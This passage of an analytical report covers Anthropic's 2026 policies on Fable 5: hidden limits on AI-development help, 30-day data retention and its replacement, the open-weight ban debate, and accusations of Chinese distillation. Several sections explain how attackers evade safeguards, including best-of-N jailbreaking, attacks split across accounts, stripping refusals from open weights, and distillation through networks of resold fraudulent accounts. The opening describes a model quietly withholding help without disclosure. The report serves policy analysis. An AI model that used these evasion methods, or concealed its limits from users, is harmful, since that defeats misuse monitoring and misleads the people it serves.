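Anthropic could have achieved most of its purpose by refusing openly from the start. It was already visibly blocking most biology requests because it did not yet have a more precise filter. It could have done the same for AI development and narrowed the filter later. More AI researchers would have received answers from Opus 4.8 in the first weeks, and some would have complained, but they would have known which model they were using. Anthropic switched to that approach within days, which suggests that it could accept the loss of secrecy.

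### The withdrawn signature

The backlash may have lost Anthropic support in court, but this is much less certain. AI Catalog's *Anthropic policy shift blindsides business partners*, citing MSN, reports that an OpenAI employee withdrew their signature from a brief backing Anthropic against the Pentagon. It does not name the employee or give a reason. It connects the withdrawal to an Anthropic policy change that had surprised the company's partners, but does not identify that change as the hidden limit.

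It is also unclear which brief the employee had signed. More than 30 people at Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, backed Anthropic in March, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* (Briseño, 2026) reported on June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, that employees of the two companies had told a California federal court about the dangers of autonomous weapons. Given that timing, anger about the limit could explain a withdrawal, but the timing doesn't show that it did. Even a confirmed withdrawal would be weak evidence of OpenAI's position, because everyone who signed the March brief did so in a personal capacity, as *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* (Irpan, 2026) emphasised.

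### Later versions of Fable

Users had little time to try the visible limit before US export controls took Fable 5 offline on June 12. Anthropic was still defending its limits on answers when the Journal's article appeared in late July, several weeks after the model returned.

On September 1 Anthropic introduced Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again as one model with two levels of safeguards. The opening summary of its *System Card* (2026) for the pair gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of areas in which Fable 5.1 has extra restrictions. The absence of AI development from these examples doesn't mean Anthropic had lifted the limit on it, since the summary of the June card named the same two areas while that limit was in force.

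## The 30-day data retention rule

Fable 5 came with another condition that angered business customers, which Anthropic announced openly. From June 9, any company that wanted to use the model had to allow its requests and Claude's answers to be stored for 30 days, even if its contract said Anthropic would store nothing. Some companies objected to any copies of their secrets being kept. Others feared that somebody at Anthropic would read the copies, or that Anthropic would train models on them. Critics often treated these concerns as one, but Anthropic's written terms deal with each differently.

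### Where copies of a request can remain

Suppose a lawyer pastes a client's contract into a startup's review tool, which adds its own instructions and sends the whole text to Claude through the API. The computers running Claude have to process the text to answer, so they hold it briefly whatever the agreement says. The startup may also save the exchange in its own logs, and if it buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, that company may have a copy too. A promise by Anthropic to delete its own copy doesn't apply to those copies.

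Some features can't work without storage. According to Anthropic's developer page *API and data retention*, the company keeps data for 29 days when a customer submits a batch of requests for Claude to answer later. Uploaded files stay until they expire or the customer deletes them, and the containers where Claude runs code can hold data for up to 30 days. Zero data retention covers none of these features, and Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block them. A programmer using any Claude model could therefore put a client's documents into storage without noticing.

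### What zero data retention promised

Under zero data retention, Anthropic stores neither the request nor the answer after replying. Customers always had to ask for it, and Anthropic approved only some of them. It covered the API, and Anthropic offered a separate version for Claude Code to qualified enterprise accounts. The ordinary chat apps were not eligible.

Zero data retention always had exceptions. Anthropic could keep text when the law required it or to combat misuse, and it kept the results of its safety classifiers even when it deleted the text they had checked. If its automated systems flagged a conversation, it could keep the requests and answers for up to two years.

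### What changed with Fable 5

The new rule covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and took effect the day they were released. Consumers and businesses on ordinary terms saw no change. Companies with zero data retention could keep using older models as before, but their requests to Fable 5 returned an error until they turned storage on. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned clients that the requirement overrode existing zero-retention agreements, which was true only for companies that chose to use the new models.

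Anthropic's spokesperson told the Journal that the rule applied only to Fable and Mythos, which was accurate and still is. But Anthropic wrote the rule for a category, "Covered Models", to which it can add any model it considers capable enough. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as added on August 31 and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as added on November 9. A company that insists on the old arrangement can keep using the older models, but these fall further behind the newest ones with each release.

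Anthropic keeps the data for at least 30 days, then deletes it automatically unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep it. The two-year limit for flagged conversations still applies.

The same rule applies to customers who buy Claude through a cloud company, but the data isn't always stored in the same place.

| How the customer reaches Claude | Who holds or handles the stored data | What the customer has to change |
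|---|---|---|
| Directly, or through Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | The setting for one workspace |
| Amazon Bedrock | It stays in Amazon's cloud | The retention setting in Bedrock |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | It stays in Google's cloud | The retention setting in Google Cloud |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Needs a separate Azure subscription |

A workspace is a section of a customer's account with its own settings, so a company can turn on storage for one project without changing the settings for others.

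Guidance on where Bedrock customers' data would be kept was confusing at first. Amazon told customers in its launch announcement that their data would leave Amazon's security boundary once they opted in, and programmers discussed the news under the title *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic*. By late July, Anthropic stated on its help page that the data stayed in Amazon's cloud. Many companies use Bedrock precisely to keep their data there, because they have already approved Amazon to store sensitive material.

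### The spokesperson's two assurances

According to 凤凰网科技, the spokesperson assured the Journal that employees could not view any stored conversations and that Anthropic would not train new models on them.

The assurance about employees was too strong. Two days before the Journal's article, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* stated that "by default, no Anthropic personnel can read your retained conversations," but it also described a controlled process through which a small set of approved reviewers may open a conversation, for example when an automated system flags it for potential harm. Anthropic records each instance in a log that reviewers can't change. The spokesperson may well have said "by default" too, and the words may have been lost in the retelling, although 卜 gives the same absolute version.

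How much this matters depends on how often the systems flag something and what they classify as harmful. In a hypothetical case where they flag one request in 10,000, a company that sends a million requests a month would have about 100 of them open to human review. A software company might not mind, but a law firm might object to even one, particularly if its client is a security company whose ordinary work looks like hacking.

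The assurance about training holds up much better. Anthropic tells developers that it never uses retained data for model training without the customer's express permission. In its June launch announcement, it went further and ruled out any purpose unrelated to safety. That should also rule out using the data to plan new products, which is closer to what the startup founders feared. The announcement's promise about training referred to "new Claude models", which on its own might have left room to train safety classifiers on customers' requests, but the wording for developers covers model training in general.

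Customers still have to take Anthropic's word for this, and its promise about stored conversations doesn't cover all the data it collects. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI both collect metadata, which is information about how customers use the service. Anthropic told the outlet that it aggregates and anonymises this metadata and doesn't train on it. Zero data retention wouldn't have prevented this collection, so a startup worried about Anthropic copying its product already had reason to worry before June.

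A company may object to storage, human access or training without objecting to all three. A bank may believe that Anthropic won't train on its data and still have no right to let an outsider read it. A hospital may trust the reviewers but worry that someone will steal a month of records.

### The case for keeping records

Anthropic argues that some attacks can't be detected from any single request. Its help page gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. A safeguard that blocks 99% of such requests when tested one at a time has about a 95% chance of letting through at least one of 300 (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

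This isn't the best example for Anthropic, because it was already keeping classifier results under zero data retention, and 300 near-identical warnings from one account would be conspicuous even without the text. The argument is stronger when every request looks innocent. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, giving reporters such a case. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A classifier may have no reason to flag either conversation, so no record would remain to connect them. The attack is even harder to detect when the attacker spreads the work over several accounts.

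OpenAI agrees with Anthropic about the problem, which helps Anthropic's case. OpenAI was courting the customers the rule had upset, and could have told them such monitoring was unnecessary.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a September 1 post, added stolen credentials to the list. A thief using a bank's login looks like the bank until someone compares the traffic with what the bank normally sends. Anthropic wrote that it had seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse over the previous few months, including cases involving stolen credentials. It did not report how many of those cases it had found through stored records, or how many it would have missed if it had kept records for only seven days. This is a reason to keep records for some period, but Anthropic doesn't explain in the help page or the post why that period should be 30 days.

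The rule would also be a poor way to collect training data secretly, because it mainly affected cautious customers with good lawyers, and Anthropic promised them in writing that it would not train on their data. In an August risk report, which Axios quoted, Anthropic wrote that it expected the rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Anthropic wrote this two months after the rule took effect, when customers had already complained, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic foresaw these risks, but it does show that Anthropic was keeping the rule despite knowing about them.

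### The case against

In *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, Lutkus (2026) warned people in those industries to consider the rule before putting another sensitive document into Fable 5. Anthropic itself later explained that many regulated companies can show certain material, such as privileged legal documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports, only to people with the right training and clearance. Taking on another company that stores such data is also a lot of work, even for a customer that trusts Anthropic completely, because the customer has to notify its own clients and update its contracts with them.

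Data that a company stores is also subject to court orders. In 2025, during the New York Times' copyright lawsuit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI's customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never stored their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, from DeepLearning.AI, distinguishes a promise not to train on customers' data from a promise not to store it, partly because a court can demand any data on a server. Anthropic's terms let it keep data past 30 days when the law requires it.

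Storing requests also gives an intruder more to steal in a breach. Under the rule, a law firm that sends 2,000 requests a day has up to 60,000 of them in storage at any time. Without storage, an intruder would have to intercept requests as they passed through. Encryption and access logs reduce the danger, and most firms already keep many confidential documents with cloud companies, but they chose to store those documents. The 30-day rule creates an extra copy that they didn't want, kept mostly to protect other people.

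HIPAA, the American health privacy law, was less of an obstacle than some warnings suggested, because it doesn't require a supplier to delete patient information immediately. Anthropic's arrangement for such data relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and the company tells customers who use it that they don't also need zero data retention.

### One company's choices

A hypothetical company summarises doctors' notes for 40 clinics. It uses Opus 4.8 directly from Anthropic with zero data retention, and it has promised the clinics by contract that no supplier stores the notes. In June it wants to use Fable 5 because its summaries of long, complicated histories aren't good enough.

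It can keep its current arrangement, which adds no risk but doesn't improve the summaries. Or it can turn on storage in a separate workspace and use Fable 5 there for programming and for tests on made-up patients, while keeping real notes under the current arrangement. This second option is sensible and costs little. Its main danger is that an engineer might paste a real note into the wrong workspace while debugging.

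To use Fable 5 on real notes, the company could sign a business associate agreement, the contract HIPAA requires of suppliers that handle patient information. It would have to check which setups Anthropic allows for covered models under that agreement, and it couldn't use Claude Code on the notes. Then it would have to ask 40 clinics to change their contracts. If it bought Claude through Bedrock, the notes would stay in Amazon's cloud, which the clinics might accept more readily, but they would still be stored. The company could also try OpenAI, or run an open-weight model on its own machines and handle the security itself.

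In September, Anthropic offers eligible customers temporary zero data retention on Fable. But the offer is for a customer's "own internal business applications", and this company sells its summaries to others, so it would need Anthropic to agree to separate terms for products built on Claude.

By December the company can apply for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's replacement arrangement, which puts the monitoring records in the company's own cloud storage. Anthropic charges nothing, but the cloud provider bills for storing and moving the data. If the company also wants to control the encryption key, it loses structured outputs on Fable, a feature that makes Claude answer in a fixed format other software can read. A company that feeds summaries into clinics' record systems probably depends on that feature. It also has to decide who will review the alerts. With a small staff, it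 might reasonably conclude that Opus is good enough for another year.

### Companies that objected

Microsoft was the first large company to act. *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, a PYMNTS article citing Reuters' account of a report in The Verge, says that on June 10, the day after the release, Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers evaluated the terms. Kanchwala's *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* adds that the block applied to internal use of GitHub Copilot and that employees could still use Claude models with zero data retention. Microsoft was meanwhile selling Fable 5 to its own cloud customers. It evidently objected to the terms, since it kept the other Claude models.

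The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to expose its private questions. A single leaked copy can spoil the questions for every later model.

In September the complaints spread to companies doing sensitive corporate work. The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* named all three among firms that had started to demand new guarantees, or to cut back or end their use of models. By then customers feared that Anthropic or OpenAI could learn from their intellectual property. Tom's Hardware traced the issue to Anthropic's June rule, but the rule can't fully explain it, because OpenAI still offered zero data retention and faced the same suspicion. Some of these customers no longer trusted any lab with their secrets, and Nvidia and Palantir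 were also backing open-weight models that summer.

The Information's June story "Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners" was mostly about competition, not the retention rule. According to the summary in The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, it covered the hidden limits on AI research, Claude Design, and Anthropic's habit of building products that rival its customers'. It also reported that Anthropic had asked Figma and Canva to be partners for Claude Design weeks before the launch, then added so many features just before release that the product competed with theirs. Quinn Slack, chief executive of the coding startup Amp and a longtime Anthropic customer, complained that a single winner in AI models could "stomp their customers". None of this is evidence about stored data, but it helps explain why some customers suspected the worst when Anthropic introduced the retention rule.

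### What OpenAI and Google offered

On August 19, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that eligible API customers could use its most capable models without OpenAI storing their requests or the answers. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that would look for patterns across a customer's requests and send OpenAI only a label for the type of activity. The text would stay on the customer's machines, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned a wider release and a technical paper for September.

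On paper, OpenAI's offer was better for customers than Anthropic's June rule, even though OpenAI accepted the same argument about attacks spread over many requests. The difference was smaller on some access routes. In the Bedrock thread, a programmer quoted Amazon's documentation to show that Amazon kept OpenAI traffic for up to 30 days if a classifier had flagged it, which is still much less than keeping all traffic. The offer also excluded people on OpenAI's consumer subscriptions.

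Google sells Claude and also competes with Anthropic. The 30-day rule applies to customers who use Claude through Google's Agent Platform, as it does everywhere else. For its own Gemini models, Google's cloud terms in 2025 barred it from training on customers' data without permission. Customers could get zero data retention by turning off temporary caching and obtaining an exemption from the logging that Google used to investigate abuse. Anthropic had offered roughly the same arrangement before Fable 5, when approved businesses could avoid having their data stored.

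### The rule since September

The day after OpenAI's post, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule, and Anthropic confirmed this on September 1. Anthropic had designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, including a group representing the security chiefs of the largest US banks. That work takes longer than a day, so OpenAI's announcement can't have caused the change, although it may have affected the timing.

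Under the new arrangement, the customer can keep the monitoring records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen credentials. They send any alerts to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to see them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue.

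CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstated the change. The Stack explained more carefully that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. For a bank, keeping the records in its own account removes most of the problem. But Anthropic's software still has to read the text, and DeepLearning.AI objected in its comparison that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how that would work without the company seeing anything. It is also unclear whether a court could obtain records from a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company.

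The change weakens Anthropic's original position. In August the company called its 30-day rule essential, but the new system shows that Anthropic didn't have to hold the records itself. The temporary offer is harder to reconcile with that claim, because until the new system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with no stored records and no safeguard except checks on each request as it arrived. Anthropic can answer that it had vetted these businesses, that they were using Claude internally, and that it could withdraw the offer if somebody misused it. That is reasonable, but the same arrangement would have been just as reasonable in June and would have avoided most of the quarrel with banks and law firms.

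Anthropic added Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to its developer documentation between November 25 and December 4, as a third option alongside the old zero data retention arrangement and the one for health data. As of December 2026, the 30-day rule is still the default for all six Fable and Mythos models, and companies have to qualify for the alternative. Small startups that don't qualify face much the same terms as in June.

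## Open-weight models: a security warning or protection for a business?

A company that objects to Anthropic's storage rule can run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no AI supplier sees its requests. In July 2026, it seemed possible that Washington would make the best of these models unavailable. The Beijing company Moonshot AI had just unveiled Kimi K3, which came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The White House chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries debated how far to intervene, considering options including sanctions and trade bans on Chinese open-weight models. They held off for the time being after Silicon Valley objected, as The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* reported,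 citing the New York Times.

Many of the objectors blamed Anthropic for the scare. On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that both labs were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that closed-model labs stood to benefit from more scrutiny of open ones. OpenAI's language was, if anything, stronger than Anthropic's. One of its executives warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). But within a week OpenAI had signed a letter defending open weights, and Anthropic had to answer the criticism alone.

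### What the letter asked for

Twenty-five companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face, published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026) on Friday, July 24. They wanted the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Because of the word "premature", a lab that expected to support some restrictions later could sign without contradicting itself.

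Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argued that a business with open weights can use a cheap specialised model for routine work and save frontier models for hard problems. They said it also keeps control of its data and avoids dependence on one supplier, which is close to what the startup founders told the Journal. The signatories never mentioned China, although officials were arguing about Chinese models.

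OpenAI and Google had signed the letter by Monday. Microsoft's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 signatories as of August 3. Amazon and Google signed even though they sell Claude through their clouds. Notion, Cognition (which now owns Windsurf) and Rogo, the finance startup that Anthropic's tools threaten, also signed. Figma and Anthropic are not on the list.

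The letter's signatories had commercial interests of their own. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, an investor's essay, points out that only a few frontier labs sell a model as their product. For almost everyone else, a model is a cost or a building block, so they want it to be cheap. Nvidia sells chips whichever model runs on them, and free models give more companies a reason to buy chips. If a commercial motive discredits Anthropic's warnings, it also discredits the letter, so both sides' arguments have to be judged on their merits.

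### The July 25 protest and the fear of a duopoly

On July 25, the day after the letter appeared, supporters of open-weight models demonstrated in San Francisco against a possible duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI. Hunter (2026) reported in *Photos* that hundreds of people had marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in a separate, larger protest two weeks earlier.

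A few days before the July 25 demonstration, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) gave the demonstrators grounds for their fear by reporting that a ban on cutting-edge Chinese models could "lock in dominance by OpenAI and Anthropic". A startup that can switch to Kimi K3 has some bargaining power over Anthropic even if it never switches. After a ban, it could still threaten to switch to an American open-weight model, but it would have less bargaining power if that model were weaker than Kimi K3.

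"Duopoly" was an exaggeration, since Google also sells frontier models and Meta was spending heavily to catch up, but the objection to concentrated control doesn't depend on there being exactly two companies. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, made that objection in early July, using Fable 5's hidden limits as the example. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) wrote that a company controlling access to the frontier can come to see itself as its governor. Konwinski objected less to Anthropic's decision to impose the limits than to its assumption that the decision was its to make. Konwinski added that "good intentions are not a governance system," while describing many people at the frontier labs as thoughtful and serious.

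### Amodei's reply, point by point

Amodei's July 27 post for Anthropic began with two dangers. He considers the primary one to be an authoritarian government building more powerful AI than the United States and using it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression at home. Whether such a model has open weights is irrelevant to this danger. Amodei wrote that the worst one might be trained in secret and given only to China's army and security ministry. His secondary concern is that someone uses a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, or that the model itself pursues aims its makers did not intend. He thinks open weights may increase this second risk.

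He then explained why banning American businesses from using open-weight models would help with neither. The Chinese government would still have its models, and terrorists are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American companies.

His first alternative was to end sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, and Amodei argued that it therefore cannot train more powerful models than the United States without American chips.

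He also wanted policies to deter industrial-scale distillation, because training on another model's answers takes much less computing than training from scratch and so lets a Chinese lab partly evade the chip controls. He thought distillation could bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.

Finally, Amodei asked for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He spoke favourably of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. The testing would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part. He thought that might be possible for biological weapons, since China has its own reasons to fear them.

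Amodei wrote that he agreed with much of the letter, and the two texts are closer than the quarrel suggested.

| Question | The letter's signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Should Washington ban open-weight models? | No | No |
| What should it do about illicit distillation? | Use targeted legal and commercial measures | The same, with policies to deter it |
| Should it restrict chip sales to China? | They did not discuss it | Yes |
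| Should developers have to test models before release? | They favoured evaluation but did not propose a requirement | Yes, if the model is capable enough |
| Does wide access help defenders more than attackers? | Yes | The opposite is at least as likely |
| Do open weights make safeguards easier to develop? | Yes | Not necessarily |

Chip controls directly affect the business of Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted the letter, so leaving them out probably made it easier to gather signatures. The last two rows concern questions of fact rather than policy. Amodei complained that the signatories had assumed the answers, which he thought should come from testing.

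### Why a release cannot be undone

The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse some requests, runs classifiers alongside it and monitors accounts for suspicious patterns. Only the trained refusals are built into an open-weight model, and anyone who downloads it can remove them by training it further on examples in which it complies. They can also leave out any classifiers, and there is no account for the developer to monitor. The letter's signatories conceded that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

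Monitoring does catch people who misuse AI. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. If those people had been running a downloaded model, its developer could not have inspected their traffic or cut off their access.

The harm a downloaded model could do depends on its capabilities once someone has removed its refusals. In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested this by training the model to be as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company did not consider highly dangerous in either field, and it added little to what other open-weight models could already do. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because of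 these results. They are encouraging evidence about one open model from 2025. The test also shows that a developer can run the kind of test Amodei wants before publishing weights.

By the summer of 2026 the models were much stronger. If Chinese labs really were only a few months behind, one of them might soon publish a model with the hacking abilities that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview from the public in April. Neither the lab nor the Chinese government could take it back after that. This warning could be right even if the open models available in July were not yet dangerous.

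The safeguards that Chinese developers add are also often weak to begin with. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. That difference has more to do with how DeepSeek trained its model than with open weights, since a jailbreak works on a model as released. A careful developer could make a model that resists jailbreaks better, but users could still remove its refusals afterwards.

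One kind of safeguard still works after a model is downloaded. Researchers at EleutherAI, which signed the letter, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2025 that they had removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model lacked that knowledge and resisted attempts to restore it by training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, but it could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. The method also suits biology better than hacking, because finding security flaws largely takes the skills of a good programmer, which developers want models to keep. Amodei mentioned related work by Anthropic and AE Studio, on what he called modular training, as a possible way to make open models safer.

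### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

The signatories' main reply on security was that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably strong models to find and fix weaknesses. This argument is most persuasive in cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it within days. Amodei gave biology as a counterexample, writing that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well.

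Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to organisations that defend important systems, so they could search their software for flaws before attackers had the same tool. Publishing the weights gives everyone the model on the same day. But Anthropic chose who got early access, and a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software was unlikely to be included. Publishing the weights would help them more. The best policy may be to give defenders private access first and release the weights after testing, though this only works if no competitor publishes an equivalent model in the meantime.

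Because of that last condition, the risk of an open release depends on what attackers already have. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 groups want help with an attack and a closed model's safeguards stop 90 of them. Publishing an equally capable open model would give those 90 the help they wanted. But if a comparable model can already be downloaded, all 100 groups already have access to that help, and a second release adds almost no risk. The first developer to publish at each new level of ability therefore causes most of the added risk. If that developer is Chinese, restricting American open-weight models improves safety very little.

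The signatories also argued that closed models can be breached, misused, or fail in ways outsiders can't see. Anthropic's customers had recently lost access to one for another reason, when US export controls took Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* argued that Anthropic, in protesting against that shutdown, had made the letter's case on its own behalf. A company running an open-weight model would have kept working. But the shutdown was possible only because someone controlled access to the model, and without that control, a developer can't withdraw a model from attackers if it turns out to be dangerous.

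The signatories' claim about transparency needs a qualification, because outsiders can test an open-weight model as much as they like but usually don't know what data the developer trained it on. They couldn't test Fable 5 properly while its limits were hidden. James Landay, a computer scientist quoted by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, said that open weights answer the question "Can I run this?" but that trusting and improving a model requires full open source, with the training data and methods published too. Few of the leading open-weight models meet that standard.

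### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends a large set of questions or tasks to a stronger model, saves the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model to produce answers like the rest. The copy costs far less than the original because the stronger model's owner has already paid for the research and computing that made those answers good.

Some distillation methods are more sophisticated. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), DeepSeek asked Claude to write out step by step the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Training on this reasoning teaches a model how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and a lab can use these grades to reward its own model for good work during training.

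Anthropic called distillation a legitimate method that labs routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. The letter's signatories said much the same. Anthropic objected to labs distilling Claude without permission, through accounts opened under false pretences, in breach of its terms and its ban on sales to China. It said the labs got around that ban by buying access from resellers who spread requests over many accounts and replaced each one as Anthropic closed it. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

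In the February post, Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On June 10 it wrote to the two leading members of the Senate Banking Committee, accusing Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to a report carried by Euronext. Anthropic's September figures were much larger. The totals below come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). They cover different periods, so the last column gives daily averages.

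| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

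Alibaba's June and September totals overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The daily rate in the June letter was only about 640,000 exchanges. Either the traffic rose steeply afterwards or Anthropic later found exchanges it had missed.

The sums are small for companies of this size. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $7.6 million at Fable 5's output price, or less with cheaper Claude models.

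### How strong the accusations are

Anthropic said it traced the February campaigns with high confidence through internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, information from other companies. It matched some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic holds the records. Anthropic also had a lot to gain from the accusation, because it makes a Chinese rival's success look copied.

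The US government has backed the charge. In April, the White House accused China-based firms of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8, three security agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound". The agencies' support is some evidence for the charge, but they may have relied partly on data from the American labs.

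*Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that on July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had targeted Fable 5 through large-scale distillation, and that the administration claimed the results had gone into Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available from June 9 to June 12 and again from July 1, about two weeks before Moonshot unveiled K3, so Moonshot had fewer than three weeks of access. Distillation in that time is possible, since Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. But Fable 5 can hardly explain most of K3's ability. Moonshot could have learned much more from older Claude models over a longer time.

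The most telling evidence that Chinese labs depended on other labs' models came from Z.AI. In October, Anthropic reported early results suggesting that its new safeguards had left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to collect. In late November, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cited people familiar with the matter as saying that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One of them partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Those safeguards would not have delayed Z.AI if it had not depended on other labs' models. The dependence was evidently not total, because the same week Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, and said it performed like models about three or four times its size.

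This also supports Amodei's claim that there are better remedies than banning open weights. Anthropic made distillation harder by changing its own service, without taking away anyone's right to download a model. Some developers did have to update their software, and Anthropic said its classifiers could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

### The $1.5 billion settlement and the charge of hypocrisy

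Suman complained that Anthropic had trained on the internet without paying royalties and now told others not to learn from Claude. Critics also cite the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

The court case helps to separate these two complaints. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that training Claude on books Anthropic had lawfully bought was fair use, which needs no permission under American copyright law. He also ruled that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use. The settlement, about $3,000 a book, covered the pirated copies.

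Anthropic can make a similar distinction about Claude. It objects to obtaining a model's answers through fraudulent accounts in breach of a contract, not to all learning from them. The distinction is coherent, but it undermines any claim to moral superiority, because Anthropic itself obtained the books by forbidden means. And to the argument that a distilled model competes unfairly with Claude, authors can fairly reply that Claude can write text that competes with their books.

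However, authors could sue Anthropic in an American court and received money, while Anthropic would find it very hard to get as much from a lab in Beijing. Current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation on this scale either, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in Fortune, so Anthropic was asking the government for help.

The charge of hypocrisy is a fair criticism of Anthropic's character and a reason to doubt the company when it calls distillation theft. But it has no bearing on whether distillation weakens the chip controls or spreads dangerous abilities without safeguards, because any such effects would be the same if Anthropic had bought every book.

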